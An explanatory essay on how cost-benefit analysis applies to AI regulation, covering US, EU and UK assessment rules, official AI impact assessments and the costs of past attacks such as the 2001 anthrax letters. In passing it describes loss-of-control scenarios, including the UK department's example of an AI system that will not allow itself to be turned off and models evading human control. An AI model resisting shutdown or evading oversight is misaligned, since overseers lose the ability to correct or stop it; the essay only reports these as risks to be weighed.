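# Cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation: harms with precedents and harms without

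## What a regulatory impact assessment has to show

Cost-benefit analysis compares all the expected costs of a rule with all its expected benefits, in money where possible. For a safety rule, the benefit is the harm it prevents. Governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally want this analysis before they adopt a major rule. They publish it in an impact assessment, the official document that sets out a proposed rule's options, costs and benefits.

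Cost-benefit analyses of rules on artificial intelligence consider two different harms. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system, for instance by having it help them make a pathogen or write malicious software. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. Misuse has partial precedents in attacks carried out without AI. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and senators. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world in 2017. The anthrax and sarin killed people, and NotPetya left companies with large bills and insurance claims, so analysts can add up the losses from each attack. Loss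 of control has no comparable record. Whether a rule against either harm can pass a cost-benefit test depends on which inputs the calculation needs and where analysts can get them.

### The steps in order

*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) sets out the steps for American agencies. Jeffrey Clark was then acting administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews US agencies' major rules and their analyses. An agency starts by naming the problem and asking why the market has not already solved it. Clark told agencies not to assume that a market failure exists or that a single rule would correct it, and to quantify any failure they find. With AI, the obvious candidate is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, the victims of an attack planned with a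 model's help have usually neither sold nor used the model.

The assessment next needs a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. This may differ a good deal from the present. If most AI developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, analysts should credit a rule that makes testing compulsory only with the tests it adds. If models are becoming more capable every few months, the danger without the rule may be growing too, and a baseline fixed at today's level would understate the benefit. Clark allowed agencies to use several baselines where the future is unclear, as long as they say which one each figure belongs to.

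The agency then compares options, which usually differ in strictness or in their mix of provisions. Clark wanted the effects of these options quantified as far as feasible. Unless a statute directs otherwise, the agency should choose the option with the largest net benefit, which may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

Costs include firms' spending on compliance, the government's administrative spending, lost time, and the value of products that buyers get later or not at all. One of Clark's footnotes is particularly relevant to AI, where many proposed rules require reporting and disclosure. Information about safety practices makes people safer only if it leads someone to act, and an agency that claims the benefit of that action must also count its cost. The costs of a rule requiring developers to report test results would therefore include the cost of the reports and, if the agency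 counts prevented attacks as a benefit, the cost of any safeguards adopted because of the reports.

Benefits are harder to value, because few of the things a safety rule protects have a market price. The largest benefit is usually deaths prevented. Regulators value these using the value of a statistical life, a sum for one prevented death that economists infer from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. In the United States it is about $10 million. Economists usually derive it from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 a year more. If 10,000 workers take the riskier job, on average one more of them will die each year, and together they accept 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million in extra pay for bearing that risk.

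Jobs differ in more than risk, so economists use statistical methods to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of education, industry and region. Others study what buyers pay for safer products, or ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. These methods do not agree closely, and national figures also differ. British transport officials use somewhat more than £2 million, a figure originally based on surveys. Despite its name, the number is only a price for small risks spread over many people, and it does not imply that a given person would agree to die for $10 million.

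Costs and benefits rarely fall in the same year, so analysts discount: they convert future sums into present ones by shrinking them at a fixed yearly rate. American agencies have long used two rates. The lower, 3 percent, approximates how consumers trade spending now against spending later; the higher, 7 percent, approximates the pre-tax return on private capital, on the reasoning that a rule may displace investment. The choice can decide an ordinary case. Take a rule with a one-off cost of $6 billion and benefits of $500 million at the end of each of the next twenty years. At 3 percent those benefits are worth about $7.4 billion today and the rule passes. At 7 percent they are worth about $5.3 billion and it fails. (Over centuries, discounting becomes a question about what one generation owes another, which a twenty-year rule hardly raises.)

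Finally, Clark asked agencies to present the important uncertainties, for example by stating how probable an effect is, and reminded them that a formal quantitative uncertainty analysis is compulsory once a rule's effects exceed $1 billion. In such an analysis, an agency replaces single figures with ranges and probabilities and reports how often the rule's benefits exceed its costs. This work is demanding but routine for pollution or road safety. It requires ranges that someone can defend, and whether anyone can do that for harms that have never occurred is disputed.

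### One formula, three difficult inputs

For a harm that may or may not strike in a given year, the whole procedure comes down to one line:

**annual net benefit = (reduction in the yearly probability of the harm × loss if it happens) − yearly cost of the rule**

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size, and a rule's benefit is the amount by which it lowers that loss. The rule in the line above makes the harm less likely without changing its size. Some rules reduce the size instead, or reduce both. A stockpile of antibiotics, for example, does little to deter a poisoner but reduces the number of deaths. If *p* and *L* are the probability and the loss without the rule, *p′* and *L′* are their values with it, and *C* is the yearly cost, then the net benefit is (*pL* − *p′L′*) − *C*. When *L′* equals *L*, this becomes (*p* − *p′*)*L* − *C*, which is the formula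 given in words above.

The formula is easy to apply when the data are good. Suppose a vehicle rule prevents 50 deaths and costs $300 million a year. At $10 million per statistical life, the yearly benefit is $500 million and the net benefit is $200 million. If the benefits and costs are spread evenly over 250 million people, the rule lowers each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 5 million, which is worth $2 to each person and costs each person $1.20.

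Suppose that a stricter version would prevent 60 deaths for $450 million. Its net benefit is $150 million, so the agency should prefer the milder rule, although ten more people will die each year under it. Saving those ten would cost $15 million each, more than the value the agency puts on a life. Many people object to this step, but maximising net benefits requires it, and an AI rule would go through the same comparison.

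The figure of 50 deaths is based on data from tens of thousands of road deaths a year in the United States, along with crash tests and the experience of earlier rules. Analysts have much less evidence about rare harms. Suppose an attack would cause $20 billion of damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, and a rule would halve that chance at a cost of $60 million a year. The expected benefit is 0.5 percent of $20 billion, or $100 million a year, so the rule has a net benefit of $40 million a year. If the true chance is 0.2 percent, halving it is worth only $20 million a year, and the rule has a net cost of $40 million a year. Few analysts could tell from the historical record which of the two probabilities is right.

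Probability is therefore the first difficult input. The second is the loss, which for a rare event may have to be estimated from one or two past cases, or from none. The third is the rule's effect on either of them, which tends to get the least attention. In the example, the result depends as much on the word "halves" as on the $20 billion, so an analyst who had the probability and the loss exactly right could still go wrong by assuming the rule's effect.

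### The American duty and the circular now in force

In the United States, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to weigh a regulation's benefits against its costs. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order had allowed agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi 2026, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*). Clinton's order is looser, requiring "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". It also acknowledges that some benefits and costs are hard to quantify, so an agency does not have to show in dollars that the benefits exceed the costs.

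An agency must do the full analysis for a rule that may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that may materially harm the economy, the environment, public health or safety. According to the Department of Transportation's guide *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, $100 million in benefits, in costs or in transfers in any one year is enough. Since April 2025 the requirement has also covered previously exempt agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it would apply to a new AI rule from almost any federal agency. Acts of Congress and state laws do not need such an analysis. But Clark instructed agencies writing the first rule under a new statute to measure the rule's effects against a world without the statute, so the analysis includes the effects of Congress's own decision.

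Circular A-4, a manual from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent body, explains how to do the analysis. It has changed twice in three years. The original text dates from September 2003, and the Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell noted that the new version dropped the 7 percent discount rate and started from 2 percent, with rates for the distant future falling gradually to 1.1 percent. The new version also gave more attention to who gains and who loses, and to climate effects outside the United States. According to *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) in The Regulatory Review, these changes generally strengthened the case for regulating.

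The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 took effect on March 1, 2024 for proposed rules and some others, and on January 1, 2025 for the remaining final rules, according to the archived White House page *Regulatory Matters*. By the end of January 2025, President Trump had signed the order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which instructs OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB did so in February, when the revision had applied to the last group of final rules for only weeks.

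In April 2025 Clark was already telling agencies to use 3 and 7 percent, the rates in the 2003 text. Nothing since then points to another replacement. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated July 19, still sorted rules under Executive Order 12866 by the $100 million threshold, which the Biden administration had raised to $200 million. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) argued in November for exempting tax rules from OIRA's requirement, which would be pointless if the requirement had lapsed. These two sources concern whether the requirement is still in force and don't establish which edition of the manual agencies must use, so the case for the older edition rests on the 2025 order and Clark's instructions. On that evidence, the 2003 text applies in December 2026.

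A new rule must now pass a second test as well. Under *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), an agency issuing a significant rule with any net cost must find ten existing rules to repeal and offset the new cost with savings from repeals. Benefits such as prevented harm do not count towards the offset, although they still count in the first test, under Executive Order 12866, which Clark called the primary governing order. A rule can be exempt from the second test if the benefit-cost analysis shows that it mainly serves national or homeland security and OIRA agrees that certain further conditions are met. An agency might seek this exemption for a rule against AI-assisted weapons, but for a rule on loss of control it would first have to persuade OIRA that the danger is a security matter.

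OIRA and the courts may enforce the duty more or less strictly, and the present administration has loosened it for repeals. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, the last of whom did much of the wage research behind the value of a statistical life, object that it has told agencies to choose which rules to repeal by whether a statute requires them, regardless of the costs and benefits of repeal.

### The European and British duties

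In the European Union, the European Commission drafts legislation and, under a 2016 agreement with the Parliament and the Council, must assess any initiative likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. An internal panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews each draft assessment, and a proposal normally needs the board's positive opinion before it can go forward. The duty covers bills as well as technical rules, so it applies to a statute such as the EU's AI Act, whereas an equivalent American statute would need no assessment. The Commission's 2021 Better Regulation guidelines cover the steps described above, and the accompanying toolbox recommends a discount rate of 3 percent. In the United Kingdom, government departments assess their own bills and regulations, and an independent body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, comments on the quality of the larger assessments.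 Under the framework that ministers adopted in 2023, the committee generally examines measures with a net direct effect on business of £10 million a year or more. Departments use the method in the Treasury's *Green Book*, whose 2022 edition set a discount rate of 3.5 percent for the first thirty years, and a lower one for effects on health and life.

### When a benefit has no figure

All three systems let a government adopt a rule whose main benefit nobody has been able to quantify, but they differ in what they require instead of a figure.

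American agencies must describe a benefit they cannot quantify and weigh it together with the quantified ones. Clark went into more detail about costs than about benefits. An agency that cannot put a monetary value on a cost should identify it, explain why, set out what it does know and ask the public for data. The weight given to the cost then depends on how significant and how certain it is. That standard leaves unclear how much weight to give a benefit that is enormous but very uncertain. The 2003 circular adds break-even analysis as a fallback, in which the agency works out how much harm the rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. OIRA has recently been generous with the unquantified benefits of repealing rules. JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation* describes a memorandum of October 2025 under which considerations such as private liberty and market freedom can justify a repeal.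 Executive Order 12866 does not distinguish between repeals and new rules on this point, so an agency could at least argue that an unquantified gain in safety deserves the same consideration.

The Commission's guidelines call for quantifying effects where that is feasible and proportionate to the stakes, and for a reasoned description where it is not. They also permit multi-criteria analysis, in which officials score each option against several goals without converting every effect into euros. The British *Green Book* likewise lets an unpriced benefit influence the choice of option if the department describes it and supports it with evidence. It recommends switching values, which show how much an estimate would have to change to alter the decision.

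These allowances suit a rule with one hard-to-value item among many that are easier to value, but a rule against catastrophe may have only hard-to-value benefits. For this reason, Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed amending Circular A-4 so that agencies facing extreme risks would produce both a quantified analysis and a full written argument, and would not rely on the numbers alone where these depend on tiny probabilities of huge losses. The essay responded to the 2003 text, which does not explicitly discuss catastrophic risk and which was reinstated in 2025. When Phillips-Robins wrote, no public regulatory assessment had tried to value the prevention of bioterrorist attacks or the regulation of a misaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from those of the people responsible for it.

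### What a past event can supply

Neglect may explain both omissions, but loss of control is harder to price than misuse. For misuse, an analyst can estimate the loss from past attacks. The anthrax letters killed five people and left buildings to decontaminate, and both can be given a monetary value, though the next attack may be far larger or smaller. Past attacks help only partly with probability. A count of attempts over several decades gives a rough yearly rate for a world without capable AI, which the analyst must then adjust for uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could do without it. Past attacks provide almost no evidence about the rule's effect, since no AI developer was in a position to refuse the attackers' requests. For loss of control, all three inputs are missing. No past event provides an estimate of the loss. The absence of events does not put the probability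 near zero, because systems that could plausibly escape human control are very recent, if they exist at all, and a short quiet period is weak evidence about the years to come. A regulator can find out whether a safeguard works in a test, but nobody has seen one prevent, or fail to prevent, an actual loss of control.

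## What official assessments of AI rules have counted

Since 2021, officials in Brussels, London, Washington and California have estimated what particular AI rules would cost. None quantified the harm from a catastrophe, whether caused by misuse or loss of control. Most did not quantify any avoided harm, even harms such as discrimination, for which some data exist. A lack of precedents therefore cannot fully explain these omissions.

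### Britain in 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing. Under the mildest option, existing regulators would apply a set of advisory principles. Under the department's preferred option, those regulators would have support from a central team and a legal duty to have regard to the principles. The strictest option would create a single AI regulator with binding requirements like those of the EU's AI Act. The totals below cover ten years, in 2019 prices, discounted at 3.5 percent.

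| Option | Costs | Priced benefits | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory principles | £203.4m | £35.9m | −£167.6m |
| Duty on existing regulators (preferred) | £387.0m | £35.9m | −£351.1m |
| Central AI regulator | £7,566.7m | £56.7m | −£7,510.1m |

The figure of −£167.6 million, which has its own summary sheet, is for the advisory principles, not the department's preferred option, a duty on regulators. Counting only the costs and benefits given in pounds, doing nothing is better than all three options. The advisory principles are also better than the duty, which costs nearly twice as much for the same £35.9 million of benefit. The department preferred the duty because it expected regulators to act on a duty more often than on advice, and so to prevent more harm. It put no monetary value on that difference, but rated the benefit of the advisory principles as low and that of the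 duty as medium.

All of the £35.9 million is extra profit for AI companies. The department reasoned that regulation makes people trust AI more and so buy more of it. For 2023 it multiplied an assumed gain in trust (0.05 points on a five-point scale) by the share of perceived risk that AI regulation can affect (40 percent), the effect of perceived risk on the intention to buy (0.12), the industry's revenue (£11,232 million) and a 10 percent profit margin. The result was £2.7 million. Greater willingness to share data added £0.1 million. The 0.12 comes from research on online shopping, and the department acknowledged that it had no data for some inputs, such as the starting level of trust.

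This kind of calculation can count a disaster only as lost sales. The department noted that a serious incident is more likely without good regulation, but the consequences it named were product boycotts and weaker demand for AI.

The department came closest to putting a monetary value on a harm in a worked example on discrimination. A 2018 study had put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of that and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the gain would be £127 million. The department rounded this to £100 million and left it out of its totals. It could not say what period the £127 billion covered because the study was no longer online. If the £100 million were a yearly gain, it would be worth more than £800 million over the ten years assessed, which would turn the preferred option's loss into a surplus.

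The department also described both kinds of catastrophe in its discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could take on any task requiring human-level intelligence. Someone could program such a system to do something devastating, or the system could pursue a harmless goal by destructive means. One of the department's examples was a system that does not allow itself to be turned off. The department concluded that building the capacity to regulate such systems would be prudent, but it did not assign the danger a monetary value.

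The trust estimates are based on a model that the government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, described in *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023). The consultants modelled how regulation would change the size of the AI market through bans on certain products, compliance costs, customers' trust and investors' uncertainty. They added the government's own costs and those of firms that build AI for their own use. Bans had by far the largest effect on the market's value. The consultants wrote that the benefits of preventing harm could not yet be quantified, and they warned readers against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone because a key benefit of regulating AI appeared only in the text. In the annexes, they observed that most such studies, including the one behind the EU's assessment, estimate only the cost of compliance.

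### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that complying with the proposed AI Act would cost between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. According to the full report, which the Council of the European Union circulated to member states, officials expected at most €65 billion of investment in AI in 2025 and classed 5 to 15 percent of applications as high-risk, the category that bears most of the duties. They assumed the duties would add 4 to 5 percent to costs, and 5 percent of 15 percent of €65 billion is just under €500 million. For an average system costing €170,000, they put the extra cost at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body has to check the system. Human oversight would cost users a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which officials left out of the total.

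The draft gives no figures for the benefits. Its table of benefits, reproduced in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), lists "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable", which a note defines as "impossible to calculate". In the section on safety, officials mentioned software that manages critical utilities, where a failure could have severe consequences, but did not estimate how likely or costly such a failure would be.

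The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft in December 2020. It found the options vague, the link to planned liability rules unclear and the costs for small firms poorly explained. When it approved the second draft in March 2021, its only remaining criticism was that officials had not justified their cost figures or given sources for them. The board did not object to the missing benefit figures in either opinion.

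The 2021 assessment also does not cover the duties in the Act that relate most closely to catastrophe. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must now assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons among these risks. The Commission's proposal contained no such duties. A negotiating paper from the Council of the European Union (2023) shows that legislators were still settling them at the fifth round of final talks, and SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes them as a substantial change from the proposal. Under their 2016 agreement with the Commission, the Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate. Neither appears to have published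 an assessment of these duties.

### Savings without losses

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "Digital Omnibus on AI", which would postpone the high-risk rules and lighten several other duties. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) pointed out that the Commission's own toolbox requires an assessment whenever there is a choice between policy options. Two months before the proposal, the Parliament had asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal.

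The Commission estimated that the amendments would save as much as €429.5 million a year. About €223 million of this comes from no longer requiring firms to ensure that their staff understand AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from postponing the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, maintained that the amendments preserved the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates one-sided, and on the postponement the criticism is hard to answer. If the high-risk rules prevent any harm, each year of postponement loses a year of that benefit. The Commission had never estimated the benefit's monetary value, so its figures include no cost for the postponement. Negotiators agreed on the amendments on May 7, 2026, and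 the Parliament approved them on June 16, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Washington and California

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies developing the most advanced models or owning the largest computing clusters report to it every quarter. The proposal was based on a 2023 order in which President Biden named help with weapons and evasion of human control among the dangers of such models. Rinehart (2025) collected the official figures in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Commerce expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across "between zero and 15 companies", and did not convert the hours into dollars. It gave no figure for the harm the reports might help prevent.

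Nor did it have to. At $100.61 an hour, the rate that California's economists used for lawyers, 5,000 hours cost about $500,000 a year, far below the level at which an agency must produce a full analysis. Reporting rules are cheap, so the government can impose them on the developers of the most dangerous systems without ever estimating the danger. (President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final.)

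California requires an assessment of major state regulations, and its privacy agency commissioned one for new rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Under the rules on automated decisions, a business that uses software to make significant decisions about loans, housing, education or jobs must tell people and let them opt out. The economists assumed that each affected business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000. They estimated the statewide cost of these rules at $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. All the rules together would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year, including $2 billion for the cybersecurity audits.

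The economists did put a monetary value on one avoided harm, the cybercrime that better security should prevent. They could start from the losses that victims already report. They had no reason to value an avoided catastrophe, because an applicant's right to opt out of a lender's software has little to do with one.

### Are the cost figures too low?

Industry groups have objected to the cost estimates in these assessments. Three, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was a serious underestimate. One chief executive estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even at the higher figure, fifteen companies would pay about $12 million a year in total, so the rule would still have been well below the threshold for a full analysis.

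Rinehart tested the official figures by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed in the first year.

| Rule | Official estimate | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule | 333 hours | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 450–640 | 480–730 | 80–300 |

Rinehart concluded that agencies systematically underestimate the burden. The chatbots' answers only partly support this. ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figure for the Commerce rule and mostly below it for the Californian one, and Claude's answer on the Commerce rule was four times ChatGPT's. More importantly, Rinehart did not compare any of the answers with the hours a real firm had spent. Without that comparison, a high answer does not show that the official figure is too low, and Rinehart called the exercise no more than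 a gut check.

The article's ten-year totals also look wrong. Rinehart put the official cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion, discounted at 2 percent. But $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine comes to between $1.9 billion and $2.9 billion, about a tenth as much.

Rinehart had better evidence in a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its auditors examined 200 official estimates of paperwork burden and found large errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Official figures are therefore unreliable, but not consistently low.

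In Europe, the dispute has been about which costs to count. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, estimated that the AI Act would cost more than €30 billion by 2025 (ITIF, *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*, 2021). CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that had worked on the Commission's supporting study, replied that the Center had apparently applied an upper-bound rate of 17 percent to all spending on AI. Most AI systems fall outside the high-risk category, and the rate did not account for precautions that firms would take anyway.

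The Center had a stronger case about quality-management systems, a firm's internal procedures for documenting and checking its work, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most makers of AI systems supposedly had such procedures already. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the expense would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40 percent. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, confirmed that the Commission had dropped some categories of cost included in its supporting study, but faulted the Center for treating the Commission's assessment and that study as one document.

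Commission staff acknowledged in 2025 that several of the costs estimated in 2021 could be higher. According to a recital in the Council of the European Union's text of the amending act, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities have made the burden "heavier than expected". The Commission therefore underestimated the cost in Europe, though nothing it has acknowledged comes near €30 billion.

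### Does the procedure demand a figure for harm?

The European Commission's board approved an assessment with no priced benefits, and the British department recommended an option whose priced costs were more than ten times its priced benefits. Both cases are evidence against an argument that critics of cost-benefit analysis sometimes make, that a rule against an unprecedented danger is bound to fail because the method requires quantified harm.

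American practice is less strict than people who make this argument assume. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 of the most economically significant federal rules issued between 2015 and 2018, and found that agencies had quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of them, or 22 percent. OIRA also stops few rules. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review and that OIRA sends back fewer than 1 percent. These figures leave out the rules that OIRA weakened and those that agencies never submitted because they expected trouble. They also predate the changes of 2025. An agency that must find ten rules to repeal before it can issue a costly new one may give up long before OIRA reads its analysis.

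Courts are a greater risk, but they seldom reject a rule because its analysis lacks numbers. Opponents challenge most major rules in court, and agencies typically lose about 30 percent of the cases, though the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 percent by July 2019. Most challenges concern procedure or legal authority. Judges who do review the analysis usually ask whether the agency was "arbitrary or capricious", and an agency can generally pass that test by giving a reason for each contested choice.

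One ruling deals directly with a harm that is rare, vast and hard to price. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), fund companies complained that a financial regulator had not quantified how much its data collection would help prevent future crises. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule and wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, later argued that courts should uphold even a $600 million rule against financial crises without a figure for its benefits, although he thought it wise for an agency to supply a break-even analysis.

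In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the appeals court for the western states went further and faulted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for leaving terrorism out of an environmental review partly because it could not quantify the risk of an attack. The review covered a storage site for spent fuel at a California power plant. The court held that the commission could study likely kinds of attack and their consequences without a numerical probability. The ruling carries less weight today, because a second appeals court declined to follow it in 2009 and the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer heavily to agencies in environmental reviews. It also concerned only environmental review, which is a separate duty from cost-benefit analysis.

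Courts have struck down rules when agencies were careless about costs. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule on the election of company directors, partly because the SEC had neither quantified certain costs nor explained why it could not. An agency writing a rule against loss of control over AI could therefore probably describe the main benefit without quantifying it, if it explained why and carefully assessed the compliance costs.

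The agency's greater worry would be its legal authority. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The decision did not change how courts review an agency's facts and forecasts, so it leaves the treatment of unquantified benefits largely unchanged. But Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, so an agency has to rely on older statutes, as Commerce did when it based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Judges now decide for themselves whether such statutes authorize rules on AI.

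### Measures that nobody has to assess

Many measures do not require a cost-benefit analysis. American statutes are exempt, so California assessed its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions but did not need to assess SB 53, its 2025 law on catastrophic risks from advanced models. Executive Order 12866 also exempts rules that concern a military or foreign-affairs function of the United States. It still covers procurement rules and rules on trade in non-defence goods, which would include export controls on commercial AI chips.

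The largest gap in official assessments may be that they leave out decisions to do nothing. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argued that OIRA's procedure is almost entirely reactive, because costs and benefits are compared only after an agency proposes a rule. If an agency ignores a danger, OIRA has nothing to review. This would matter little if agencies were always eager to regulate and OIRA only needed to restrain them, but Livermore doubted that they are, especially when the risk is catastrophic. No agency has clear responsibility for advanced AI, most of the people at risk live abroad or have not yet been born, and both voters and officials find very small probabilities hard to think about.

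OIRA has been more active before. Under George W. Bush, its administrator John Graham sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular actions, and one sped up the labelling of trans fats in food. Livermore proposed extending the practice through a regular review of catastrophic risks. OIRA and other agencies would look for measures whose benefits justify their costs, and would recommend legislation where agencies lack the power to act. OIRA would need more money and staff for this.

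Livermore thought the obstacles were mainly institutional, and claimed that available steps against almost every kind of catastrophic risk, including risks from advanced AI, would pass a cost-benefit test under existing methods. The essay gives no worked example for AI. The kind of review it proposes would have to produce one, and its staff would need estimates of how probable a catastrophe is, how much loss it would cause and how much the proposed steps would reduce the risk. None of the official assessments has supplied these estimates.

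## What the anthrax letters, Aum Shinrikyo and NotPetya cost

The published cost figures for the anthrax letters, Aum Shinrikyo's attacks and NotPetya vary widely in quality. Some come from invoices and company accounts, and others from statistical models. The best known, $10 billion for NotPetya, comes from a White House assessment that outsiders have never seen.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

The anthrax letters, sent in at least five envelopes in September and October 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A scientific review panel found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish who sent the letters, according to the archived encyclopaedia article *2001 anthrax attacks*.

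At $10 million each, the deaths come to $50 million. The government paid the first victim's widow $2.5 million, but it did so to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so that sum doesn't measure the value of a life. Making sure that public and private buildings were free of anthrax cost several times as much as the deaths. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia of Concordia University in Montreal used government audit reports and other material to estimate that cost at $320 million. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) reported that they had counted testing in 26 buildings and cleaning in seven.

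Most of the money went on the mail system. ASIS International's *Lessons from the Anthrax Attacks* (2005) put the cost of cleaning up postal buildings at more than $200 million. The Brentwood sorting centre in Washington accounted for about $130 million of that. The last federal building to reopen, a sorting centre in Hamilton, New Jersey, stayed shut for more than three years (Wein, Liu and Leighton, *HEPA/Vaccine Plan for Indoor Anthrax Remediation*, 2005).

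The $320 million figure is the best documented for the episode, but it is a single estimate, even if other researchers often repeat it. *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy* cites the same study for a figure of more than $290 million for decontamination alone. It also gives the number of contaminated facilities as 23, not seven. Many of the 23 may have needed little work, and it is unclear how much of that work the $320 million includes.

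Medical costs are less certain. Zacchia and Schmitt (2018), in *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks*, estimated them at about $177 million. They took the numbers of exposed, treated and sick people from journals and news reports, used actual costs where available, and filled the gaps with high, low and best estimates from other research. The largest part was spending by the "worried well", people who sought antibiotics without any sign that they had been near a contaminated letter. Their worry had some basis, since about 18 million pieces of mail passed through two contaminated sorting centres before they closed, according to *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001*. The woman in that report may have caught the disease from a letter that picked up spores in the mail.

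Disruption is the hardest item to measure. Mail rooms closed around the country, thousands of congressional staff took antibiotics for weeks, and laboratories ran more than a million tests (Government Executive, *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural*, 2011). In November 2001 John Potter, the postmaster general, told senators that the attacks could cost the Postal Service as much as $5 billion, including about $2 billion in lost revenue. Potter was asking for money, and a recession and the September 11 attacks were also reducing mail volume. By the end of 2002 Congress and the president had provided about $760 million.

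Clean-up, medical spending and the value of the five lives lost add up to about $550 million. The FBI spent more than 600,000 hours on its investigation, according to its 2010 summary, which at $100 an hour would add $60 million. This total mixes prices from different years and omits the delays to the mail. The FBI has estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion, but that figure is usually quoted without a breakdown.

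Analysts who include later spending on biodefence put the cost of the letters at roughly $60 billion, about a hundred times the cost of the response itself. The federal government spent that much over the following decade on civilian programmes for vaccines, laboratories, stockpiles and detectors, up from well under $1 billion a year before the letters.

There is a case for counting the increase, because much of it would not have happened without the letters, and a rule that prevents an attack also prevents the political reaction to it. The same reasoning justifies counting the antibiotics that people bought out of fear.

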